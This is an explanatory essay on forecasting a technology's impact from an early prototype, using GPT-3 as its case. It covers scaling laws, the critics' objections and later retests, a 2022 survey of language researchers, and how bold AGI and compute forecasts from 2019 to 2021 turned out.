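# Forecasting a technology's impact from an early prototype: the reaction to GPT-3 and error bars over long periods

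## What was GPT-3, and what does it take to forecast from a prototype?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer program that produces text. The American company OpenAI described it in a research paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected outside users that June. It was the largest known model of its kind, and it could translate, answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and write passable news stories, but not reliably. That made it a prototype, an early working version of a technology, shown to the public before it is reliable, cheap or widely used. Some experts dismissed the technology based on this early version, while some enthusiasts forecast human-level AI within three years from the same evidence.

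### How GPT-3 works

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate writing, software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a single page. During training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

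In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that they had trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Most of the tokens came from web pages, and the rest came from books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 kept its architecture with one modest change. OpenAI improved the model by scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation with much the same design.

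The paper's title refers to a change in how people use such a model. The usual method had been fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of labelled examples of one task. In few-shot learning, the user types a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern without further training. One prompt in the paper pairs the faulty sentence "I eated the purple berries" with its correction, then adds another faulty sentence, "The patient was died." GPT-3 continued with "The patient died."

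This made it very easy to try a new task. In an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, the computer scientist Christopher Callison-Burch recalled testing GPT-3 on the subjects of his students' dissertations. He judged that he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognised one from its training, and they suspected that the answer varied from task to task. The difference matters to a forecaster because a system that only recognises tasks has less potential than one that can learn new ones.

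### What it could and could not do

GPT-3's results were uneven. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given a few examples, against a previous best of 68.0%. Other researchers had recently found that a doubling of model size had raised the score on the same test by 1.5 points, and concluded that further scaling was the wrong path.

In arithmetic, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Memorisation does not seem to explain the correct answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the sum.

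They also gave groups of about 80 Americans a mix of real news articles and machine-written ones, each around 200 words long. Participants distinguished GPT-3's articles from real ones with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Yet on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which most people would find easier than writing a news story, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

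Brown and colleagues openly described GPT-3's weaknesses. It repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence in long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It needed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, was expensive to run, and reproduced the biases of its training data. They also predicted that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits and that some other method would probably have to supplement it. The candidates they named included learning from human judgments and adding images.

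Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, a review of the model's commercial prospects, cites a rough measure of how much more reliable it was than GPT-2. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that he had to read about 100 samples of GPT-2's fiction to find one worth showing to anybody, but only about five of GPT-3's. That was a twentyfold improvement, but four samples in five were still not worth showing, which helps explain why people disagreed about the model.

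### Why size mattered to forecasters

GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, and there was already a formula for what such a step should bring. Its subject is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next. Lower is better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls as a power of model size N, provided that data is not the bottleneck:

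L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, with N₀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a 117-fold increase multiplies it by about 0.70. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and of computation. The same work implied that a developer with more computation should use most of it to make the model larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice directly to the building of GPT-3.

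A sceptic could point out that each doubling of size on this curve brings only a 5% improvement. An enthusiast could answer that the curve did not bend anywhere in the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The curve also let forecasters predict the loss of a model that nobody had yet built. This is trend extrapolation, forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of change, and GPT-3 tested it. Brown and colleagues extended the curve by two more orders of magnitude in computation and saw only small deviations. That result is better evidence about the future than any single impressive poem or essay.

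It is evidence about loss, however, and people buy models for what they can do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in a model's abilities, and the arithmetic results support this. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 paper, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition right only about half the time and every harder operation less than 10% of the time. The full model, 13 times as large, got two-digit addition right every time. The same increase in scale produced no useful improvement on the word-meaning test. So a forecaster who predicted the loss exactly could still have been badly wrong about particular abilities, in either direction.

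Even people close to the work disagreed about how much further scaling would go. In a press statement on the GPT-3 paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, OpenAI said that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling." *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at a Stanford workshop with OpenAI researchers expected the scaling trends to continue in much larger models.

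### From GPT-3 to late 2026

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced a private beta that let outside developers send text to GPT-3 from their own software and get text back. By September, when OpenAI (2020) licensed the model to Microsoft, it had received tens of thousands of applications for access. At the end of that year, Dale found that almost all of the first products were writing aids for emails, advertisements and the like, where a person could throw away a bad result. He thought question-answering and advice were too risky because nothing in the model ensured that its output was true.

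OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI built it on a successor to GPT-3, from the GPT-3.5 series, that had finished training early that year, and fine-tuned it using sample conversations written by human trainers and their rankings of the model's answers. The GPT-3 paper had suggested this as one supplement to scaling two and a half years earlier, although its use does not prove that scaling alone would have failed. ChatGPT still sometimes gave plausible but false answers, but people used it anyway, for questions and advice among other things.

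*Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a fourth-anniversary article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, collects the weekly user counts that OpenAI has disclosed since ChatGPT's release. The table shows them relative to the date of the GPT-3 paper.

| Date | Event or weekly ChatGPT users | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper | – |
| June 2020 | Private beta | Two weeks |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT launch | 2 years 6 months |
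| November 2023 | 100 million | 3 years 6 months |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 4 years 3 months |
| End of 2024 | 300 million | 4 years 7 months |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 4 years 9 months |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 5 years 5 months |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | 6 years 4 months |

IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, repeated the 1.2 billion figure on November 2, 2026. ChatGPT also has more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to 极客公园, and over 35 million people a week use OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others have large products of their own. These numbers measure reach, but they can't establish how much all this use has changed jobs or output, which is harder to determine.

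### Whether, when and to what effect

Anyone forecasting from a prototype has to judge whether the technology will improve, when, and what it will change. People often treat these as one question, but the evidence for each is different.

A capability forecast is a prediction of whether a system will improve and what it will be able to do. Forecasters in 2020 had data for this from the scaling curves and the comparison with GPT-2. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge had been close to useless and that GPT-3's was about two-thirds good. A comparison of two models is a poor basis for estimating a trend, but it does show the direction of change.

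Predicting timing requires further assumptions because the scaling law includes model size but not time. A forecaster must also guess how soon somebody will pay for a larger model, how fast chips will improve and when a company will release what it has. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, existed for months before the public could use it. Timing is hard to predict even over short periods and with inside information. OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026, but it had expected to do so earlier in the year, according to American media reports cited in Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*.

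An impact forecast predicts what a technology will change once people use it, such as jobs, output or revenue. In 2020 there was little evidence for such a forecast. When OpenAI opened the beta, it gave the difficulty of predicting later uses as a reason for controlling access. Lynch (2021) reported in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* that participants in the Stanford workshop could not say how capable models would affect the labour market.

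*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, hypothesized that performance would rise with more computation and data. It also anticipated writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents." Both expectations look good today. But the announcement gave no dates, so its timing can't be judged, and it did not estimate how many people would use such tools. A reader planning around it in 2019 would have learned little beyond the general direction of the technology.

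### Terms for judging a forecast

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. A forecast made in July 2020 that human-level AI would arrive by July 2023 had a horizon of three years.

An *error bar*, or prediction interval, is the range within which a forecaster expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability. Kaplan and colleagues came close to giving one. They expected their scaling laws to break down at or before about 10¹² parameters, and said this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. The resulting range, 10¹¹ to 10¹³, already included GPT-3, which had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters. But they gave no probability for the range, so we can't tell how surprised they would have been to see the trend continue beyond it.

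*Resolution* means settling a forecast as true or false by a rule fixed in advance. People could argue forever about whether "GPT-3's successor will understand language" came true, because it has no such rule. A forecast with one would be "By the end of 2022 an OpenAI model will score at least 70% on the word-meaning test, with no more than 32 examples in the prompt."

*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 made twenty separate claims about GPT-3's successors and gave each a 70% chance. If the forecaster was well calibrated, about fourteen should come true. If all twenty do, the forecaster was too cautious. We can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single claim, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

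## Why did experts dismiss GPT-3, and where did their reasoning fail?

The critics of 2020 had tried GPT-3 or read its scores closely, and most of the failures they reported were real. Several of them claimed no more than that, but those who went wrong inferred that models of its kind would never do what GPT-3 could not do that summer.

### The main criticisms

The first detailed criticism came within days of OpenAI's paper, from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had experience in machine learning and had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2. Nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2." Researchers had already learned from GPT-2 that making such a network larger improved its performance, and nostalgebraist thought they learned very little from a second, larger demonstration. GPT-3 also did only fairly well on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that researchers built after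 models had mastered an easier set. Its score rose with the first worked example in the prompt and then barely moved as more were added.

In the discussion under the post, nostalgebraist went through OpenAI's results task by task. On many tasks, the few-shot score had levelled off by 175 billion parameters, below what fine-tuned models achieved. On others, the results were too noisy to show a trend. In practical work, nostalgebraist had spent a few days preparing labelled examples and got better results than were achievable without them, and so expected that people who wanted a tool would "always" prefer fine-tuning. This was the most careful of the early criticisms because it examined how performance changed with model size instead of relying on a handful of bad answers.

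In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. They printed six failures. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 sent a lawyer with a stained suit to court in a bathing suit. In a third, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

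Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 learned only how words relate to other words, and nothing about the world. They described its method as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting." In one of their tests, GPT-3 continued a story about someone who mixes grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it by saying that the drinker dies. They thought it did so because sentences about being thirsty and unable to smell often come before a death in stories, whereas a person would work out whether the two juices are safe to mix. They added that GPT-2 had failed in the same ways, and that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit."

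In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker questioned the model using the prompt OpenAI recommended for question answering. GPT-3 correctly named the president of the United States in 1801 and the city in the northwest corner of Ohio. It also answered that a foot has two eyes, that Queen Elizabeth I was president in 1600, and that the number before 10,000 is "nine thousand and ninety-nine." Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could not reject a question or admit ignorance. Many people who shared his examples left out his warning that the prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

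In 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller raised an objection that did not depend on any particular mistake. They argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. As Quanta Magazine recounts, they imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that learns to reproduce the patterns in people's messages but has no idea what life on land is like. They allowed that large language models might become important components of a full solution, but called them "not nearly-there solutions," in a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *GPT-3 Is “Mindblowing” If You Don’t Question It Too Closely*. The same article quotes Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, who compared GPT-3 to a very tall skyscraper in an oil-rich country, which takes a lot of money and engineering to build but adds nothing to scientific knowledge.

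Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played down GPT-3 while forecasting a large impact from AI. He wrote in July 2020 that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 "sometimes makes very silly mistakes." In the same message, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, he wrote that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse."

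### The argument from present failures

Getting from these criticisms to a dismissal of the whole technology takes an argument like this:

1. GPT-3 fails at tasks that require understanding.
2. It fails because of the approach, which is to predict text with a large neural network. More parameters, more data or better prompts will not fix it.
3. Therefore, technology built on this approach will not matter much.

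Nobody disputed the first premise, since OpenAI's own paper listed many failures. The second premise matters more because it is a forecast. If GPT-3 failed because it was too small or badly prompted, its failures in 2020 were little evidence of what models would be able to do in 2025.

The evidence for the second premise, that the approach itself caused the failures, was thin at the time. Marcus and Davis inferred the cause from the type of mistake and from the resemblance to GPT-2's mistakes. But Yejin Choi saw a large improvement in common sense between the two models, and OpenAI found that two-digit addition had become reliable with size alone. If a failure disappears because the same network got bigger, the approach can't have caused it. The flat curves nostalgebraist found were better evidence for the premise, although a curve can be flat for more than one reason.

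The last step also assumes that people won't make much use of a system that lacks understanding. Few of the critics claimed this. Marcus and Davis wrote that "other commercial applications may emerge as well." They denied that GPT-3 was an important step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason as broadly as a person, and said nobody should trust its output. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti called it "uninformed science fiction" to see GPT-3 as the start of general AI, according to *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to them. They also warned about the consequences of machine-written text on a massive scale, so they weren't forecasting small effects. Bender later wrote about the dangers of ever larger models, which suggests she expected people to use them.

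Some critics made forecasts about use. Van den Broeck expected academics and companies to be happy to use large language models, but he didn't think the models would fundamentally change progress in AI. He was wrong, at least about research on language. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. The forecast that users would always prefer fine-tuning was partly right. OpenAI fine-tuned the model behind ChatGPT, but it did so once for everybody, and users just type what they want.

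The psychologist Steven Pinker came closest to making the full argument for dismissing GPT-3, in an essay on whether larger models would avoid its blunders. He admitted that such models had proved his intuitions about what a huge network could do wrong. But he argued that people use language to express intentions, which GPT-3 had no way to represent, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or to write articles and legal briefs, except as a stunt. Yet the first GPT-3 products, which Dale reviewed in 2020, already included aids for writing email. Pinker attributed GPT-3's limited use to the limits of the approach, when it was mostly due to how new the technology was.

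### What a wrong answer can prove

Gwern Branwen, who expected larger models to keep improving, disputed the second premise by questioning the prompts. His rule was "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence." A right answer shows that GPT-3 had what it needed to produce it, but a wrong one could come from a confusing prompt, too little room for context, the way the software splits words and numbers into tokens, or an unlucky random choice. He would consider that the model lacked the ability only after ruling these out.

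Branwen's best example is the word-meaning test, on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing in OpenAI's paper. Nostalgebraist had listed it among the tasks where scores were flat and the gap was unlikely to close. Branwen reports that better prompts raised the score above 70%, so the apparent limit of the approach was at least partly the result of a bad prompt.

The complete results, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, support him too. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts at two settings, one where GPT-3 always picked the most probable token and one where it chose more freely. At least two of the six prompts published as failures came out right at the other setting. At the freer setting, GPT-3 got the dining table into the living room by taking it apart. In another prompt, a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette.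 The published continuation turns to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but when GPT-3 always picked the most probable token, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

They had anticipated this kind of reply. In their article they showed that GPT-3 answers the grape juice question correctly if the prompt asks whether the mixture is dangerous or safe, but they wrote that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That was a good answer for anyone who planned to rely on GPT-3 in 2020, but it is a weaker one for a forecaster, because if an ability shows up under some prompts, further training might make it dependable.

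Branwen's rule also has problems. A right answer is convincing only if a lucky guess is unlikely, and the reworded grape juice question had two options, so a random guess would have been right half the time. In the later essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist added that a person who tries many prompts and keeps the best one is supplying knowledge too. The test then measures the person and the model together. Changing a prompt to fix one failure can also cause others. Davis tried a prompt that let GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions like those Lacker had asked. GPT-3 then also gave that answer to some meaningful questions and replied "I don't know" to many easy ones.

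Taken literally, the rule would also stop anyone from ever concluding that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. Branwen applied it less strictly. When he tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a count is odd or even), he looked at the probabilities behind the answers, which stayed at almost exactly 50:50 no matter how many examples he added. That is decent evidence that an ability is missing, and much better evidence than one silly answer.

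### What happened when people tried the same prompts again

If the approach was to blame, later models of the same type should have kept failing in the same way. Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave the six published prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He counted four answers as right and gave half a mark for the lawyer prompt, where the answer treated a bathing suit as improper but suggested the court might forgive it. He also tried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, taken from an earlier article by Marcus. The newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked.

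Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, fairly objected that Alexander had tested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. GPT-3's answers also varied from run to run, so some of the six failures would probably have turned into successes even if OpenAI had changed nothing. When Davis and Marcus reran all 80 of their examples, they found only a slight improvement overall, and some answers had got worse. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted the frogs on a log after two left and three joined in 2020, but got the number wrong in 2022.

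In 2023 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it answered every one correctly.

| Model | Prompts | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 runs of about 80 examples | Marcus and Davis | 71 right, 70 wrong, 16 flawed |
| Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 examples from the same set | Davis and Marcus | 40 right, 32 wrong, 8 flawed |
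| Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | The 6 published failures | Alexander | 4.5 out of 6 |
| Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | 9 prompts that GPT-2 had failed | Alexander | 5 to 7 out of 9 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | The same 6 and 9 together | LessWrong contributor | 15 out of 15 |

The success rate on the full set rose from 45% to 50%, but with so few examples, a change that small could be due to chance. Marcus and Davis had also designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones the game handled well without keeping a record. The 45% therefore doesn't measure how good GPT-3 was at common sense, and they themselves called their totals "essentially meaningless."

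The wrong answers also changed in ways that the count of right answers doesn't show. Davis and Marcus noted that the 2022 model was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, and that its errors were subtler. They also marked strictly. In one example, a diner has cold soup and no spoon, and GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one. They counted the answer as a failure because it went on to suggest a fork or a straw if there were no spoons.

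By 2023 the prompts were famous and had probably entered GPT-4's training data, so its perfect score may overstate the improvement. Commenters pointed out that the web pages containing the prompts mostly showed GPT-3's bad answers, which would not have helped GPT-4 much. One of them changed the details of a couple of prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is a small check, but I know of no reason to doubt that the improvement was real.

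These retests count against the second premise, at least for the failures that Marcus and Davis chose to publish. GPT-4 was still a large network that predicted text, and it did not make those mistakes. The retests don't show that size alone removed them, because OpenAI also changed its training methods.

Marcus denied that his argument rested on the specific failures. He granted that the answers were getting better but denied that they reflected comprehension. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. He had also conceded that fixing particular mistakes doesn't prove intelligence, since a programmer could fix everything people complained about in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from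 the 1960s, without making it intelligent.

So the two men disagreed less than it seemed. It is very safe to forecast that a new model will fail at something, but that is of little use to anybody who wants to know what the model will do. The forecast that it would keep failing at these particular things was useful but risky, and it turned out to be wrong. Davis's list of later tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, gives an idea of how far he had to move to find failures. In 2020 he was asking about grape juice, and in July 2025 he was setting problems from high school and introductory university mathematics.

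### What language researchers believed in 2022

Doubts about scaling were common among specialists. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), GPT-3's field, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Of the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computation that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field.

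The survey also asked respondents to guess what share of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%. The gap between this guess and the share who actually agreed was the largest in the survey. Researchers who doubted scaling were in a large majority but thought the field was about evenly split. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models had not reflected what most researchers thought.

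It would be unfair to say that the 83% who rejected the statement were wrong. The statement covers every important problem, allows until the end of the century, and rules out any new technique, so a person could reject it and still expect enormous progress. Since 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution, most of those who doubted the approach didn't conclude that AI would matter little.

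Other answers are easier to check against events. About half the respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years. The second prediction has a date and a threshold, so it can be scored in 2032. The sample leaned towards American academics and covered only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But those sampling problems are too small to explain a 30-point gap between what respondents believed and what they guessed their peers believed.

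### What the critics got right

Marcus and Davis were right to tell readers that they could never really trust GPT-3's output. GPT-3 made up presidents when Lacker questioned it, and for years afterward language models kept producing false statements as fluently as true ones. The critics' advice was sound for anyone deciding whether to let GPT-3 answer customers unsupervised.

Models in late 2026 are far more reliable, and the leading ones no longer make the simple mistakes about juice and furniture. They can still invent facts, so a reader who needs to be sure has to check. The critics' warning left open how much people would use a system with this fault. Hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT while it was still making things up, because a draft or an explanation can be useful even if somebody has to check it.

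nostalgebraist's later reflections are unusually useful because they show which parts of the criticism lasted. In a 2021 essay, nostalgebraist argued that prompting "tends to vastly underestimate" what a model can do, which is close to Branwen's position, and pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 had only matched a fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google model about 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores suggested, or the extra size had improved it very little, and OpenAI's tests could not distinguish the two.

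The same essay forecast that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal." They would automate routine work with language, but they would stay weak at abstract reasoning and little would come of it. The forecast of impact has held up well, but the one about reasoning has not. In a later look back at the original post, nostalgebraist stood by most of its criticisms of the paper but admitted to one mistake. It had seemed obvious to nostalgebraist that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, so it was a complete surprise when OpenAI decided to sell access to a model that worked that way. nostalgebraist had judged the method against what experts already did, but many people could not fine-tune a model at all, and for them typing a request was better than anything they had.

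### Why one famous mistake proves little about dismissal

People remember the dismissed prototypes that went on to succeed, but they have little reason to talk about the ones that faded away, where the critics were right. The case of GPT-3 therefore can't show that experts who dismiss a prototype are usually wrong.

The effect can be large. Suppose experts dismiss 100 prototypes, and 10 of them succeed anyway. If people retell the stories of 8 of the successes and only 2 of the 90 failures, anyone who learns from those stories will conclude that the experts are wrong 80% of the time, when they were wrong 10% of the time. In reality the rate could be much higher than 10%, but people couldn't learn that from the stories either, because the stories they hear depend so heavily on what others choose to retell.

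The argument about GPT-3 had the same problem on a smaller scale. Enthusiasts shared its best poems, and Marcus and Davis discarded the prompts that AI Dungeon got right. A comment under *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that critics like to share bad samples even more than other people like to share good ones. Alexander then retested only the failures. The examples were all real, but the way people picked them made it impossible to work out how often GPT-3 succeeded.

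To measure how often experts are wrong to dismiss prototypes, someone would have to list prototypes as they appear, record what experts say about each, and follow them all for years, including the unremarkable ones. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, describes how GPT-3 overcame most of the failures that Marcus had found in GPT-2, and how GPT-4 then overcame most of GPT-3's. This is good evidence about language models, and a forecaster in 2022 should have given it weight. But GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are successive versions of one technology, so they count as roughly one case in judging whether experts are usually wrong to dismiss prototypes.

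## How did the bold forecasts of 2019 to 2021 turn out?

In 2020 the blogger behind phylliidadev wrongly predicted on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, the blogger's 2023 review of the forecast, is useful because it explains the reasoning as well as the result. Other people who were impressed by language models made narrower, more conditional or more detailed forecasts, and some of those did much better.

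### The one-to-three-year forecast

The blogger argued that a model that could predict all text as well as a person would have to be able to reason, because text includes academic research, arguments and conversations. GPT-3 seemed to the blogger to be getting close to human performance at using and understanding language, and general intelligence might follow once a model surpassed it. Branwen's rule that a bad answer doesn't prove a missing ability made GPT-3's failures easy to discount, because users kept finding prompts that got it to do what others had said it couldn't.

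By 2023 the blogger had used ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thought the most practical obstacle to automating jobs was reliability. Companies could not automate a job with a model that could in theory do it 80 to 90% of the time. Small error rates also build up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

The blogger had also expected major improvements in the design of language models, because successive designs for image generators had needed less and less data. Researchers tried many alternatives to the transformer, the 2017 design that GPT-3 used, but at billions of parameters none beat small modifications of GPT-2. GPT-3 was also not most of the way to human ability, though the blogger had thought it was, and covering the remaining distance might take far more computation.

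The blogger still believed that predicting the next word was enough and that only the timing was wrong. The blogger corrected the timing with a rule of thumb, "multiply any estimate a software engineer gives by 6." An estimate of 1 to 3 years became 6 to 18, which moved the window to 2026–2038.

Multiplying by a constant is a reasonable correction for somebody whose estimates are always too short by about the same factor. It also widened the window from two years to 12, which better reflected how little anybody knew. But the factor of six did not come from the blogger's own record. A single miss shows only that the original estimate was too short, so a factor of two or 20 would have fitted the evidence just as well. The latest date was also still three times as far away as the earliest, although someone whose forecast has just failed has good reason to increase that ratio as well as move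 the dates later.

The correction also doesn't address why the original forecast failed. If models lacked computation, a forecaster could estimate how much more they needed and how fast companies were adding it, but past growth in computation would be little help in predicting the date if they needed a new design. The blogger gave no probability for the new window and no test for AGI. The choice of test matters a lot because the review anticipated a world in which AI can do every job done on a computer while plumbers and hairdressers keep their jobs for years, and some people would call that AGI while others wouldn't. The new window opened this year, and the revised forecast can't fail before 2039.

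### A hundred times larger within months

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made a narrower forecast in July 2020 about what companies would build next. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones defined an overhang as a period when people can build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. Jones thought GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to build models 100 times as large, on timelines "measured in months."

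The argument was mostly about budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computation and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. A hundred times GPT-3's computation would cost $500 million at the same price, and Jones thought a company could plausibly spend $1 billion or more. Jones also estimated that GPT-3's computation had cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day (a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second), and that the hardware of 2020 might lower the price to as little as $25.

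Jones also listed obstacles. With the standard design, the computation needed to read a text rises with the square of its length. Connecting 500,000 chips is a different engineering problem from connecting 500. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a single project 100 times as large would need a whole quarter's worth. Jones wrote that each of these problems might take longer than a few months to solve. The analysis supported the forecast that much larger models were possible, but gave several reasons to doubt the date.

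When the technology site Slashdot published an extract from Jones's post on July 28, one commenter called GPT-3 a giant auto-correct and another complained that AI was again failing to live up to its hype.

The research group Epoch AI has since estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) developers used to train large models. The table compares some of its estimates with the figure for GPT-3.

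| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Time after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 2 years 8 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | 3 years 4 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta (Facebook) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 | 4 years |
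| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 | 4 years 7 months |

Jones later took 18 months as the upper limit of "months," and no company released anything close to 100 times GPT-3's size in that time. Google took more than twice as long, and Facebook took four years. Judging by release dates makes the forecast look a little worse than it was, since companies start such projects long before they announce them. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and Gemini are also rough, but no plausible error in them would make the forecast's date correct.

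Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. Jones still thought that companies could afford much larger projects, but found that "convincing the people with those budgets" was harder than expected. Jones had reacted to GPT-3 by dropping everything to move into AI safety, and had assumed in the forecast that this reaction was close to typical, when it was very unusual. Enthusiasts can easily make this mistake, and knowing more about the technology doesn't prevent it.

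A reader who concluded from the post that companies would build models hundreds of times larger within five years would have been right, but preparing for them by the end of 2021 would have been two or more years too early. Jones also described two things that might happen at 1,000 times GPT-3's size. Either the model would be obviously superior to people at a wide range of economic activities, and investment would grow until it took a substantial share of the world economy, or progress would slow to the rates of the 2010s. Grok-3 passed that size in 2025, and neither happened. It was not obviously superior to people across the economy, but developers kept spending more. Training costs for large models have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

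### The scaling hypothesis and its conditions

Branwen was at least as impressed by GPT-3 as Jones was, but he doubted that many companies would follow OpenAI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020, he defended the old and unpopular idea that once researchers have a design that works at any size, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train ever larger networks on more data. On this view, the behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to predict all that data.

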